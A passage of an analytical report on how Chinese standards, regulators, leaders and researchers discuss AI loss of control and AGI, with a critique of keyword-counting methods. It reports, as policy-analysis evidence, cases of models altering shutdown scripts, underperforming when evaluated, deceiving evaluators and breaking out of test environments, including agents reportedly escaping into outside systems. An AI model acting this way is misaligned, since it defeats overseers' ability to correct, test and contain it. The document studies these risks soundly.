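The forum participant who expected the half-sentence on AGI to commit state resources pointed out that five-year plans usually influence the promotion criteria for provincial leaders. But the plan's headline targets don't measure AI, so they give no leader a reason to pursue AGI. The participant also expected more concrete policy documents within months. A budget or deadline for general AI in one of those documents would be much stronger evidence of a national effort than the half-sentence.

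## Loss of control in standards, regulators' texts and leaders' statements

The five-year plan has one sentence on AGI and none that contains 失控 ("loss of control"). Chinese officials discuss AI escaping human control in technical standards, regulators' guidelines and leaders' speeches instead. Among these, the closest to a series that can be compared over time is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. TC260 has published three versions, in September 2024, 2025 and 2026, each during the national cybersecurity week and under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

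The framework is voluntary. Each version contains principles, a classification of AI risks, proposed technical countermeasures and broader policy recommendations. Because the publisher, purpose and time of year stay the same, a difference between two versions is better evidence of a change of mind than a difference between a plan and a speech.

### Three versions of the framework

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
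|---|---|---|---|
| Where loss of control appears | The last of the "ethical risks", which end the list of risks | A new principle, and the top of a new appendix on trustworthy AI | A principle, the "derivative" risks and, in other words, the defects of models |
| Wording | AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future" | "Preventing loss of control"; a sudden "leap" in intelligence | 防范失控 ("prevent loss of control"); 脱离人类控制 ("break away from human control") |
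| Measures | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors | Final decisions by humans; circuit breakers | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response; a framework for managing agents |

Version 1.0 is short enough to count by hand. TC260's English edition has about 4,800 words, including headings but not the closing table that matches risks to measures. Dividing the number of hits by 4.8 gives the rate per 1,000 words.

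| Search term | Hits | Hits per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| "loss of control" | 1 | 0.21 |
| "uncontrollable" | 1 | 0.21 |
| "human control" | 1 | 0.21 |
| "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence" | 0 | 0 |
| "discrimination" | 7 | 1.46 |

The search gives the right rate for "loss of control" only by accident, because it matches the passage on misuse and outside attacks but misses the one on AI seizing control. The match for "human control" comes from advice that users in sectors such as government and critical infrastructure should make sure AI products work under human authorisation.

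The measures in version 1.0 are as uneven as the word counts. It lists two technical countermeasures for ethical risks, which are to prevent discrimination and to equip AI in key sectors with emergency controls. Such controls might help to stop a runaway system, but they weren't designed for that purpose. AI Safety in China wrote in 2024 that the technical measures largely lacked provisions for frontier risks, the dangers of the most advanced AI. Version 1.0 does recommend registering AI systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, which could be useful against loss of control, but it doesn't make that connection.

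The English edition also makes the takeover scenario sound more certain than the Chinese seems to. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), reports that in the 2024 text it "could not be ruled out" that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, creating a risk of AI competing with humans for control. The official English omits this hedge. In that version, "there is a risk" of AI doing these things and "attempting to seize control from humans". Reuters was paraphrasing, so the difference between competing for control and seizing it may come from the reporter's wording, but a journalist writing about AI escaping control had little reason to invent a hedge. Someone scoring the strength of each warning would probably score the English higher.

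Version 2.0 kept the overall structure of 1.0, added detail to every section and introduced a way to grade risks, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The drafters also extended the takeover scenario. In the new version, The Straits Times reports, AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it starts to acquire resources and seek power.

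The measures also became more specific. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025), of the American research institute Carnegie Endowment, describe a new appendix that puts human control first. People should keep the final say at critical stages of an AI system, and developers should consider "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer also quote a Chinese explainer by Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who considered the inclusion of existential risks in policy one of the most important updates. His two examples were AI used to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI whose behaviour becomes uncontrollable.

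### What changed in 2026

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves and so speed up their own progress. It calls for watching whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond human 预判和掌控 ("anticipation and control"), and for research on shared norms for 灾难性风险 ("catastrophic risks"). The framework's list of harms that need a prompt response includes harm to 人类生存发展 ("human survival and development"), which is not on the equivalent list in version 1.0. A search for 失控 ("loss of control") finds none of these passages, though they are some of the clearest signs that the drafters have very large harms in mind.

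失控 appears in the heading of the fifth principle, 可信应用、防范失控, officially translated as "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control". Version 2.0 had the same principle. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the regulator's website explained it as a defence against threats to human survival, including AI "breaking loose". In version 3.0, the first example under the heading is 智能体行为失控, the loss of control over agents' behaviour. That could mean an agent that takes over a data centre or one that deletes the wrong files.

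The word appears again in a passage on robots and drones that work in groups. The drafters worry that 单体失控, one machine going out of control, could set off a chain of accidents in a warehouse or on a production line. Most analysts looking for worries about AI takeover would not count this use.

The most concrete passage is in the section on the safety of models themselves, under the heading 行为偏离预期 ("behaviour deviates from expectations"). To complete a task, a model may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. In a box, TC260 describes reported cases in which models altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did worse on tests once they detected that they were being evaluated, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

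The drafters attribute these cases to industry reports and name no company. They may have been thinking of OpenAI's agents, which escaped in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. In August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 also got around the restrictions of a British government test. The passage is a true mention, but the events it describes may be mostly foreign.

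The category in which the drafters place loss of control matters more than any change in the number of hits. In 2024 they treated it as a future ethical risk, but by 2026 they were describing some of the behaviour that could lead to it as a defect of existing models.

The countermeasures reflect this change unevenly. The drafters put AI that breaks away from human control among the "derivative" risks, which come from AI's effects on society. The technical countermeasures for that whole category fill at most two pages of the Chinese text (pages 19 and 20), while the appendix on managing the risks of agents fills about nine. English readers may not find the countermeasures for this category, because the official translation calls it "secondary" in the chapter on risks and "derivative" in the chapter on countermeasures.

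The count of 失控 would probably rise across the three Chinese editions, but version 2.0 is also more detailed throughout, and version 3.0 has a long appendix on agents, where the word is likely to come up. An analyst would need to adjust for document length and separate the word's senses. Even then, the count would miss the box on shutdown scripts, which doesn't contain 失控.

News coverage would be a poor substitute for the documents. The official notice of the release, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), which Xinhua took from the regulator's WeChat account, contains 安全可控 ("safe and controllable") but not 失控 ("loss of control") or any other reference to AI escaping. An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes the framework to "the Chinese government", which makes a voluntary document from a standards committee sound like national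 policy.

### From framework to standards

Sheehan and Singer's subtitle refers to "growing concern" about loss of control, but their article is more cautious. They point out that version 2.0 covers nearly 30 risks and that it is unclear which ones the Party prioritizes. China has written its binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and Sheehan and Singer don't expect that to change. They also think China still gives development more weight than risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric.

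Sheehan and Singer take the framework seriously as a guide to later standards. TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry out version 1.0 four months after releasing it, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks. They take this record as evidence that the framework is mainly for a domestic audience, despite its official English translation. Its launch at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the UN General Assembly, supports their view.

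The record is weaker for loss of control than for labelling. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, who asked its members to anticipate frontier risks. The committee's priorities for the year followed in April, and AI Safety in China lists six, including agents, safety guardrails and AI that imitates people, but not loss of control. At that point, the committee had not updated its list of planned standards to match version 2.0. Work on agents or guardrails could still reduce the risk, so the missing term doesn't prove that the committee is ignoring it.

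Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, argues in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that the CAC uses the yearly updates to maintain its influence, and expects a new international organisation to represent China abroad. If Geopolitechs is right about the motive, the CAC had a reason to publish a longer and more up-to-date document each September whatever its view of the danger.

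Concordia AI joined TC260's working group in spring 2026. Membership should improve its knowledge of the committee's plans, but also gives it a stake in the committee's work being important. Its judgements are therefore more useful when readers can check them against the original text.

### Other standards and guidelines

TC260's other documents mention loss of control less consistently than the framework. Its 2024 security requirements for generative AI only advised developers to watch for deception, self-replication and self-modification. In September 2025, a week after version 2.0 of the framework, the committee issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines refer only briefly to frontier risks. This brevity is more informative than it would be in a standard on labelling, because an AI system escaping its operators would seem an obvious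 case for an emergency plan.

In spring 2026 the committee published a 90-page report on agents that lists 11 threats across what agents perceive, plan, remember and do. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes most of these as near-term problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The newsletter also cites two of the proposed measures, limits on agents' autonomy and mechanisms for intervening in a system, as signs of "some concern about loss of human control".

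This inference is reasonable but weak. A company needs a way to stop an agent that is about to send the wrong payment, even if nobody there has ever thought about AI takeover. Counting the measures as evidence of concern about loss of control would also mean counting the emergency stop button on a factory robot, which few analysts would do.

The CAC's joint guidelines on agents, from May 2026, list "operational loss of control" as a security risk beside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times. Developers must improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision over what an agent does by itself. The other risks listed suggest that the term refers to failures in everyday use. But the remedies overlap with the framework's human control system and circuit breakers, and a regulator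 worried about more dangerous agents might well start with the same rules.

### A risk named, ranked and tested

In a 2025 research report on AI safety governance, researchers at CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, acknowledge that AGI could lead to loss of control. They rank this risk as a medium-to-low priority because they think it unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China. A count of either term would treat the passage as a sign of concern but miss the priority ranking. The ranking doesn't show that CAICT dismisses the risk, because its researchers could still expect enormous harm if loss of control occurred.

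The report's purpose probably affected the ranking. CAICT says in the preface that industry urgently needs a systematic framework for action. Companies choosing what to fix this year have good reason to put frequent problems first. A ministry planning for the next decade could accept all of CAICT's estimates and still rank the risks differently.

In February 2026 CAICT added a frontier safety category to its tests with AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. The category covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The original 2024 benchmark covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and safety in applications. AI Safety in China considers the update the most comprehensive so far.

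The 2024 version did include some such topics, though. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, in its account of the CAICT report, says the earlier benchmark included "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". But the results CAICT published in May 2025 covered only hallucination, and found that all 15 models made things up more than 10% of the time. In all of 2025, CAICT published results only on hallucination and the security of coding models.

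The same gap could recur. The first results of 2026 were for agents that run on users' own devices, and many of these agents did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The categories CAICT announced for the first half of the year cover only part of the new benchmark, so AI Safety in China found it unclear when the institute would test all the frontier risks and publish the results.

| What CAICT did | What it shows about loss of control |
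|---|---|
| Named it in the 2025 report | The researchers regard it as a possible risk |
| Ranked it medium-to-low | They think it unlikely soon |
| Added it to the 2026 benchmark | They want to be able to measure it |
| Left part of the benchmark out of the early 2026 tests | Measuring all of it was not urgent, or not yet feasible |

These four actions are consistent, because an institute can reasonably build a test for an unlikely danger so that it notices when the danger becomes more likely. But an analyst who recorded only one of them would form a different view of CAICT depending on which one it was.

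### Regulators, ministers and legal scholars

On 10 September 2026, four days before TC260 released version 3.0, AI Safety in China ran the headline "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". ("AIxBio" means the use of AI in biology, including its misuse to make dangerous organisms.) The headline is good evidence that the regulator raised the subject, but poor evidence for a word count, because "loss-of-control" is Concordia AI's English wording and could stand for 失控, 脱离控制 or a description that uses neither term.

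Slogans need even more careful reading. In 2025, AI Safety in China took the repeated phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable" in an essay on national security to suggest concern about loss of control. But the essay's author applied the phrase to new technologies in general, and officials often use "controllable" for technology that foreign suppliers can't cut off or tamper with. An analyst could fairly include the slogan in a broad count of words about control, but not in a count of references to AI escaping control.

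In September 2026, State Security Minister Chen Yixin was clearer about what worried him. He named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. The word "control" in the headline refers to controlling risk, and Chen's examples were foreign models that could be used to attack China.

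Legal scholars have been more explicit than ministers. In early 2026, a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences outlined a new version of its model AI law that would require developers to guard against catastrophic crises caused by technical loss of control. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law named misuse and loss of control among the extreme risks that a law should address. According to AI Safety in China, this made a future national law more likely to cover such risks.

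It was uncertain whether China would pass a law at all. Two articles in state media in April called comprehensive legislation premature or inadvisable, but in August a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, said China was speeding up its research on the subject. Including the scholars' texts would raise a count of loss-of-control terms in Chinese legal writing, but those texts impose no legal duties.

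### What leaders said

Chinese leaders had talked about controlling AI before 2026, but often indirectly. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to driving on a motorway, where nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes are under control. According to AI Safety in China, he was arguing that safety and development support each other. Ding also called unchecked global competition in AI a "gray rhino", a likely but neglected threat. A search for control words might find the motorway comparison, but a coder would have to decide whether it is about AI escaping control at all, since "under control" refers to the brakes.

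Premier Li Qiang seems to have been more direct at the Summer Davos meeting in Dalian in June 2026. OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026) reports that he warned that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delay regulation. It also mentions job disruption, security threats and ethical lapses. Because an AI system wrote this summary, it shouldn't be counted, but it is a reason to look up Li's speech.

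Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai the following month carries more authority than any of these. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him in English as calling on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". This quotation is unusually clear. But MIRI, an American research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, compiled its list to show China's willingness to cooperate, so the list can't be used to judge how often Chinese leaders say such things.

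Two months later, TC260's drafters used almost the same list of measures in the fifth principle of version 3.0.

| Xi's speech in English, July 2026 | TC260's principle, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| "laws and regulations" | 法律法规 |
| "technological monitoring" | 技术监测 |
| "early warning" | 风险预警 |
| "emergency response systems" | 应急响应体系 |
| "strengthen the line of security" | 筑牢安全底线 |
| "prevent abuses and malicious use" | 防范滥用恶用 |

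The order is also the same, and the drafters end with 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that AI always remains under human control", which matches another line of Xi's speech. Xi had already asked for part of the list (monitoring, early warning and emergency response) in April 2025. A standards committee would be expected to adopt the leader's wording, so the principle is weak evidence of what the drafters themselves think.

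The principle's heading, 防范失控, may have passed in the other direction. It was in version 2.0, a voluntary technical document, ten months before Xi spoke of "forestalling loss of control", which would be a natural translation of it. If Xi used those four characters, they may have come from the document, but the common subject could also explain the similarity.

The English versions again translate *anquan* differently. The translation of Xi's speech uses "security" for the line that officials must strengthen, while TC260's English headings use "safety" throughout. An analyst searching English translations for "AI safety" could therefore find the standard but miss the speech it follows.

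Xi repeated the point about human control at the White House on 24 September 2026. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, quotes him as saying that "AI must be kept under human control" and calling for work together to prevent its misuse and abuse. The Business Times used the phrase in its headline, *'Under human control'* (2026). The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for reporting incidents.

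They didn't agree to slow anything down. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a coordinated slowdown among developers. China's foreign ministry called this "fearmongering", and Chinese state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Chinese officials evidently don't think keeping AI under human control requires building it more slowly, at least when an American company proposes the slowdown. An analyst who coded every use of "under human control" as support for restraint would misread Beijing's position in September 2026.

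## Counting research papers

Chinese researchers publish tens of thousands of AI papers a year, far too many for an analyst to read. To count the papers that deal with AGI, or with keeping AI under control, an analyst can either search for words, as with policy texts, or sort papers by subject, whatever words they use. CSET's China team has used both methods to study work towards general AI, and Concordia AI sorts papers on AI safety by hand.

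### Searching for the words

In a 2025 study, Hannas and colleagues examined whether the shortcomings of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT, were driving Chinese researchers to look for other paths to general AI. They searched CSET's collection of scholarly literature for "AGI/GAI + LLM" and common variants, in Chinese and English, among papers from 2021 or later by mainly Chinese authors. ("GAI" stands for general artificial intelligence.) This produced about 35 papers, and a web search found 43 more. The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic. A subject expert then reviewed the other 63 and picked out 24 that address problems between LLMs and general AI.

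The lead analyst judged the precision of the search to be 81%. Recall was probably poor, since the web search found more papers than a collection that combines several large databases.

The 24 papers are a mixed group. Only three have "artificial general intelligence" in the title, and one of those describes an energy-efficient chip that uses light, which could be just as useful for narrow AI. Another is an economics paper whose title says ChatGPT has opened up a new space for research. Zhu Songchun wrote or co-wrote six of the 24. He compares China's work on LLMs to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon.

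Hannas and colleagues conclude that major parts of China's AI community doubt that LLMs will lead to general AI, and are considering or pursuing alternatives. The public statements they quote from leading scientists support this well. The papers are weaker evidence, because the expert chose the 24 as examples and the other 39 are not described. Several of the 24 also try to reduce false answers, handle long documents or lower the cost of adapting a model, which any company selling a chatbot would want to do.

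### CSET's eight steps

*China's Cognitive AI Research*, published by CSET in 2023, is the team's largest study of the literature and sorts papers by subject. It builds on a 2022 survey by Hannas and colleagues, which described the work of about 30 Chinese organisations chosen for their professional status, accomplishments, published research and declared intentions. The 2022 survey did not count papers, but it supplied a list of keywords for the 2023 study, which followed eight steps.

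| Step | What the team did in 2023 |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose search terms in Chinese and English | Listed a dozen topics they saw as bottlenecks on the way to AGI |
| 2. Search the internet and journal databases | Found about 500 papers from 2018 to 2022 |
| 3. Select by expert assessment | Removed pure neuroscience and moved many papers on brain-computer interfaces to another study |
| 4. Use details of the selected papers for new searches | Searched by author, funding code and CNKI subject code |
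| 5. Merge the results and identify authors and institutions | Ended with 850 papers |
| 6. Assess the content | Sorted the papers by topic and judged their depth |
| 7. Identify key people and institutions | Named ten authors with seven or more papers each |
| 8. Judge where the field is heading | Concluded that China is actively researching general AI |

The dozen topics include memory, perception, reasoning, artificial emotion, self-awareness, brain-like chips and embodiment (AI that learns by moving through its surroundings). The team also collected papers that discuss AGI as an abstract goal without working on any of these topics.

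The fourth step shows how much a word search can miss. After some pruning, the team had 506 papers, about 130 of which came from searching for other work by authors they had already found. The original search terms therefore supplied at most about 376 of the final 850 papers, a recall of at most about 44% even counting only the papers the team eventually found.

The new searches also favoured well-known researchers. The team gave a paper two points if their expert approved of it, and one point each for a highly ranked journal, national funding, many citations and many downloads. They followed up a paper's authors if it scored at least three points. They also searched for leading scientists whom CSET had identified in earlier research, and looked through the websites of Chinese AI institutes.

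This makes some of the findings partly circular. Scientists known from CSET's earlier research turned up again in the papers, which CSET takes as further support for China's claims, but the team had searched for such people by name. CSET also checked 20 organisations it had earlier identified as focusing on AGI. Seventeen were in the corpus, averaging 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. A neutral sample would probably still show some gap, but nobody can tell from this one how large it would be.

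CSET's figure for Beijing has a different problem, double counting. CSET reports that five institutions there account for 587 papers, or 70% of the corpus. But 587 is the sum of the five institutions' separate totals, so a paper with authors from two of them counts twice. Such papers must be common. CSET lists 370 Chinese institutions with an average of 3.9 papers each, or about 1,440 in total, so it credited each paper to 1.7 institutions on average. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), one of the five, also works closely with two of the others, Peking University and Tsinghua. Beijing may well be the main centre, but the five institutions' real share is probably much lower than 70%.

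Papers in English were the hardest to process. Zhu Songchun's name is unambiguous in Chinese characters, but an English-language journal may print it as "Zhu, S.", which could refer to many people. The team couldn't match 30% of the first authors in English-language publications to names in Chinese characters.

CSET's totals don't form a series, because the team changed the method each time.

| CSET study | What it collected | How | Number |
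|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Papers on ten topics in brain-inspired AI | By machine | 352 |
| 2022 | Organisations | By hand | About 30 |
| 2023 | Papers on a dozen topics, or on AGI in general | Search terms, then by hand | 850 |
| 2025 | Papers containing terms for both general AI and LLMs | Word search, then by hand | 63 |

Plotting the three totals for papers would show a boom up to 2023 and a collapse after it, neither of which happened.

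### Whether precursor papers show intent

CSET concludes from the 850 papers that China's claims to be working towards AGI are genuine. But the papers don't necessarily show intent, because the team chose the topics with AGI in mind. A researcher who studies robot navigation may bring AGI closer without wanting to build it, or even thinking about it. CSET partly concedes this when it describes its subject as work that leads to AGI "by design or default", since only work done by design shows intent.

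CSET's main point about the distribution of topics is that Chinese scientists are researching all the areas that could support general AI. That result was almost guaranteed, because China has one of the largest AI research communities in the world and the team searched for each topic separately until they had papers on it. They then excluded thousands of routine papers on subjects like self-driving cars and drones because the technology wasn't advanced enough, so they were selecting papers for novelty, regardless of the authors' aims.

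The study does not compare China with other countries. The team could apply the same list of topics to papers from Britain or South Korea, where no government plan had announced an intention to build AGI. If advanced work on these topics made up a similar share of those countries' AI research, the Chinese papers would show little more than that China does a lot of AI research.

The best evidence of intent to build AGI in the corpus is the category on AGI in general, which has 61 of the 850 papers (about 7%). These papers are at least about the goal, although a philosopher who discusses AGI may have no plan to build it. The 39 papers from BIGAI are also relevant, because the institute exists to pursue general AI.

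CSET's conclusion is easier to defend as a check on claims that Chinese scientists had already made. If the leading institutes had said they were pursuing AGI but published only on traffic cameras, we would have good reason to doubt them. The corpus shows that their research was not that narrow. But the evidence of intent still comes from the declarations, which scientists and institutes have made more clearly than the state has. CSET reads the 2017 national plan as announcing that China intended to build AGI, but that reading depends on one ambiguous phrase.

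The corpus could also miss people who do intend to build AGI. The team assumed a path to AGI through modelling human cognition, and though they had a category for generative AI, including LLMs, they didn't specifically focus on it. DeepSeek, for example, builds LLMs, and its founder calls AGI the company's destination. CSET acknowledges that other paths exist and may be quicker, that countries often keep strategic research secret, and that outsiders can't reproduce the expert judgements behind the selection. The team also couldn't access the full text of Chinese theses. Judging by their titles, the theses might have contained a higher share of relevant work than the journals did.

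The team could improve the count with fairly little effort by recording whether each of the 850 papers names general AI as a goal. It has the full texts, so a word search could do most of the checking.

### Concordia AI's safety papers

Concordia AI publishes a more regular series on a narrower subject. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) describes its database of frontier AI safety papers and preprints with a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors", starting in April 2023. Papers must study frontier models, mainly large models or AI for scientific research. Concordia AI chose this rule to keep the data set clearly defined, but acknowledges that it excludes many relevant papers on smaller models. The database also leaves out military AI and most security topics, such as the theft of model weights.

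The staff sort the papers into research directions adapted from the work of the American researcher Dan Hendrycks. These include alignment, robustness, monitoring and systemic safety. Robustness means withstanding attacks and other disturbances. Monitoring covers tests for dangerous abilities and attempts to explain what happens inside a model. Systemic safety covers wider dangers, including cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes.

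| Period | Papers per month | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 | Seven-month average |
| About November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 | Six-month average |
| 2023, from April | About 7 | Average |
| 2024, to mid-December | 18 | Average |
| June 2025 | Around 36 | Single month |
| April 2026 | 57 | Single month |

The first two figures come from the report of May 2024, and the next two from the newsletter AI Safety in China's review of 2024. The last two come from the 2026 edition of Concordia AI's report, as reported in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia AI released that edition on 14 July, according to AI Safety in China.

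During 2024, AI Safety in China slightly changed its description of which papers the database includes, from those with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors to those "by Chinese institutions". The two descriptions can cover different papers. For example, the 11 key research groups in the May report included ByteDance's Responsible AI team, whose safety researchers worked in the United States, and Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company.

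The change of wording doesn't seem to have affected the numbers much, because the two sets of averages are consistent. They imply 10 or 11 papers a month at the end of 2023 and about 17 a month in the first four months of 2024, close to the average of 18 for the whole year. The early rise therefore took only a few months. AI Safety in China noted that output then stayed steady through 2024 and suggested that interest might have levelled off, but by June 2025 the monthly count had doubled.

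The last two figures are for single months, so they are less reliable than the averages. If the underlying rate were constant, two months would differ by this much only about one time in 26. But computer scientists tend to post preprints around conference deadlines, so April and June aren't fully comparable. The rise since 2024 is too large for this to explain, though the exact growth between June 2025 and April 2026 is uncertain.

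Concordia AI also counts key research groups, and this count depends more on the rules used. A group qualifies if one of its researchers is among the last two or three authors, who usually supervise the work, on at least three papers in the database. The number of key groups fell from 13 in October 2023 to 11 in May 2024 because Concordia AI had made its criteria stricter. It then rose to 24 by December. AI Safety in China described this rise as a possible sign that more researchers were making frontier safety their main focus.

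The rough doubling in the number of groups may simply reflect a longer counting period. If Concordia AI counted papers from April 2023 onwards both times, the second count covered about seven more months, which gave researchers more time to reach three papers. The monthly averages imply that the number of papers in the database also roughly doubled, from about 130 in May to 270 in December.

EconoTimes reports 28 key groups for 2026, including 20 at universities. The total is only four higher than at the end of 2024, although hundreds of papers must have appeared in between. Concordia AI has therefore probably raised its threshold for a key group again or shortened the period over which it counts papers. EconoTimes also reports that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten.

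### What a rise in safety papers means

Part of the rise may come from the requirement that papers study frontier models. Concordia AI's 2024 report listed GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as examples of frontier models and excluded GPT-3. The report contains few papers on the inner workings of models, partly because many researchers in that field use small ones. As more capable models became free to download, these researchers could switch to them, and their papers could qualify without a change of subject. This may be one reason the number and share of such papers grew in 2024, as AI Safety in China reported.

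The growth of AI research as a whole is a bigger problem, since the count can rise while safety's share of the research stays the same. The count should be divided by the total number of papers on frontier models with a substantial Chinese contribution, but that total doesn't seem to be available. For safety's share to have stayed constant, the monthly total would have had to grow by a factor of about 2.6 between 2023 and 2024, and by a further factor of 3.2 by April 2026.

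The first seems quite plausible, because many researchers were moving to large models in the year after ChatGPT came out. The second would require very rapid growth to continue, so the share more likely rose in this period, but this is a guess. The count was steady in 2024, so if papers on frontier models kept increasing through that year, the share about safety fell.

CNKI is a poor substitute for the missing total. East View's brochure lists about 159,000 journal articles on AI after 2016. Dividing CSET's 850 papers by that number gives 0.5%, but the periods differ slightly, many of the 850 are in English-language publications, and CSET did not try to find every relevant paper. The result shows only that the corpus is a tiny selection.

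The subject of the papers also matters, because Concordia AI's directions are kinds of research, and each includes work on dangers of very different sizes. The examples below all come from *The State of AI Safety in China*, but their division into columns is a matter of judgement.

| Direction | Closer to catastrophic risk | Closer to everyday harm |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Using weaker systems to correct stronger ones | Whether a model's values carry over between languages |
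| Robustness | Attacks that make groups of AI agents break their safety rules | Hidden triggers in agents that shop online |
| Systemic safety | Misuse of AI in chemistry | Watermarks for AI-written text |
| Monitoring | Tests for power-seeking and self-awareness | Tests for values such as harmony |

Robustness papers are the hardest to classify. A typical one describes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules. The same prompt might produce an insult or instructions for making a nerve agent, and the researchers may test it on both. They may also have chosen the subject because jailbreaks are easy to test and popular everywhere, without having any view on catastrophe. According to AI Safety in China, alignment and robustness were still the main research directions in 2024. The total therefore overstates the amount of work on catastrophic risk, even though the database leaves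 out some relevant work on smaller models.

Searching the sorted collection for specific words would help. AI Safety in China searched the 2024 titles for "agent" and found 17 papers, which would be about 8% of that year's total. Similar searches could look for "loss of control", "power-seeking" and "biological" in abstracts as well as titles. Someone would still have to check the results, but a few hundred papers a year is manageable.

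### Keyword maps of Chinese journals

The papers Concordia AI counts are mostly the kind of technical work that Chinese computer scientists publish in English for an international audience. These scientists' choice of subjects reflects international research trends as well as Chinese concerns. Scholars of law, ethics and politics more often publish in Chinese journals for readers in China, and few of their articles would be counted under a rule that requires research on frontier models.

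Chinese scholars often survey this second literature with keyword maps. They search CNKI, export the articles' details and load them into CiteSpace, a program by the information scientist Chaomei Chen. The program draws a dot for each keyword that authors gave their articles, and a line between keywords that share an article. Groups of closely linked dots suggest topics, and a sudden rise in a keyword's use, called a burst, suggests a new interest.

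The result depends heavily on the search string. A natural choice for AI risk would be 主题=人工智能 AND 主题=风险, which finds articles with both "AI" and "risk" in their title, abstract or keywords. This includes articles about using AI to predict credit risk or detect fraud, which have nothing to do with dangers from AI. It misses articles on 失控 ("loss of control") that use 威胁 ("threats") or 挑战 ("challenges") but never 风险 ("risk"). Researchers often also limit the search to a list of leading journals, which raises the average quality but excludes theses, conference papers and most minor journals.

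Keywords also leave out much of an article's content. An author who spends ten pages on machines that escape human control may choose 人工智能, 法律规制 ("legal regulation") and 伦理 ("ethics") as keywords, and the map will not show that subject. The dot for 人工智能 will nearly always be the largest and best connected because the search returned only articles containing that term. A burst of 通用人工智能 (the AGI term) would be more informative, but it could come from a few dozen articles written in the months after ChatGPT appeared.

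Because CNKI's exported records don't include reference lists, a map based on them can't show which works the authors cite. To find out whether Chinese legal scholars take their ideas about loss of control from Chinese computer scientists or from foreign books, an analyst would have to read the references in the articles themselves.

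## From more mentions to more concern

In September 2026 a Reuters article in The Straits Times set out three texts in order of date: TC260's framework of 2024, the expanded version of 2025, and Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai in July 2026. All three deal with AI escaping human control, and Reuters reported that the concern had reached China's "highest-level political messaging". Many analysts reason in this way. They see the words more often, or in more important places, and infer that concern has grown. The inference needs four premises:

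1. Mentions have really become more common, and the increase doesn't come from the search or the choice of texts.
2. The words refer to AI that could cause very large harm.
3. The authors mean what they write.
4. The authors influence decisions.

If all four are true, decision-makers have probably become more concerned about catastrophic risk. But they may have been just as worried earlier without writing it down.

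The premises about meaning, sincerity and influence must also hold for the added mentions themselves. Suppose 100 sincere warnings a year become 200 mentions because officials start reciting a slogan. About half of a random sample would still be sincere, even though nobody has become more worried. Small doubts also compound, so an analyst who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give only about a 41% chance that all four are true.

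### Whether the rise is real

Without published counts over time from a fixed set of Chinese texts, an apparent rise in mentions may only reflect changes in what outsiders can read. In DigiChina's forum on the Shanghai speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote that the speech contained Xi's first known mention of 失控 ("loss of control") specific to AI. But she noted that his richest earlier remarks on AI came at Politburo study sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries.

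In the full text of *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) used 失控 once, in a clause near the end, and used no term for AGI or superintelligence. A summary could easily have left that clause out, so Xi may have said something similar behind closed doors before.

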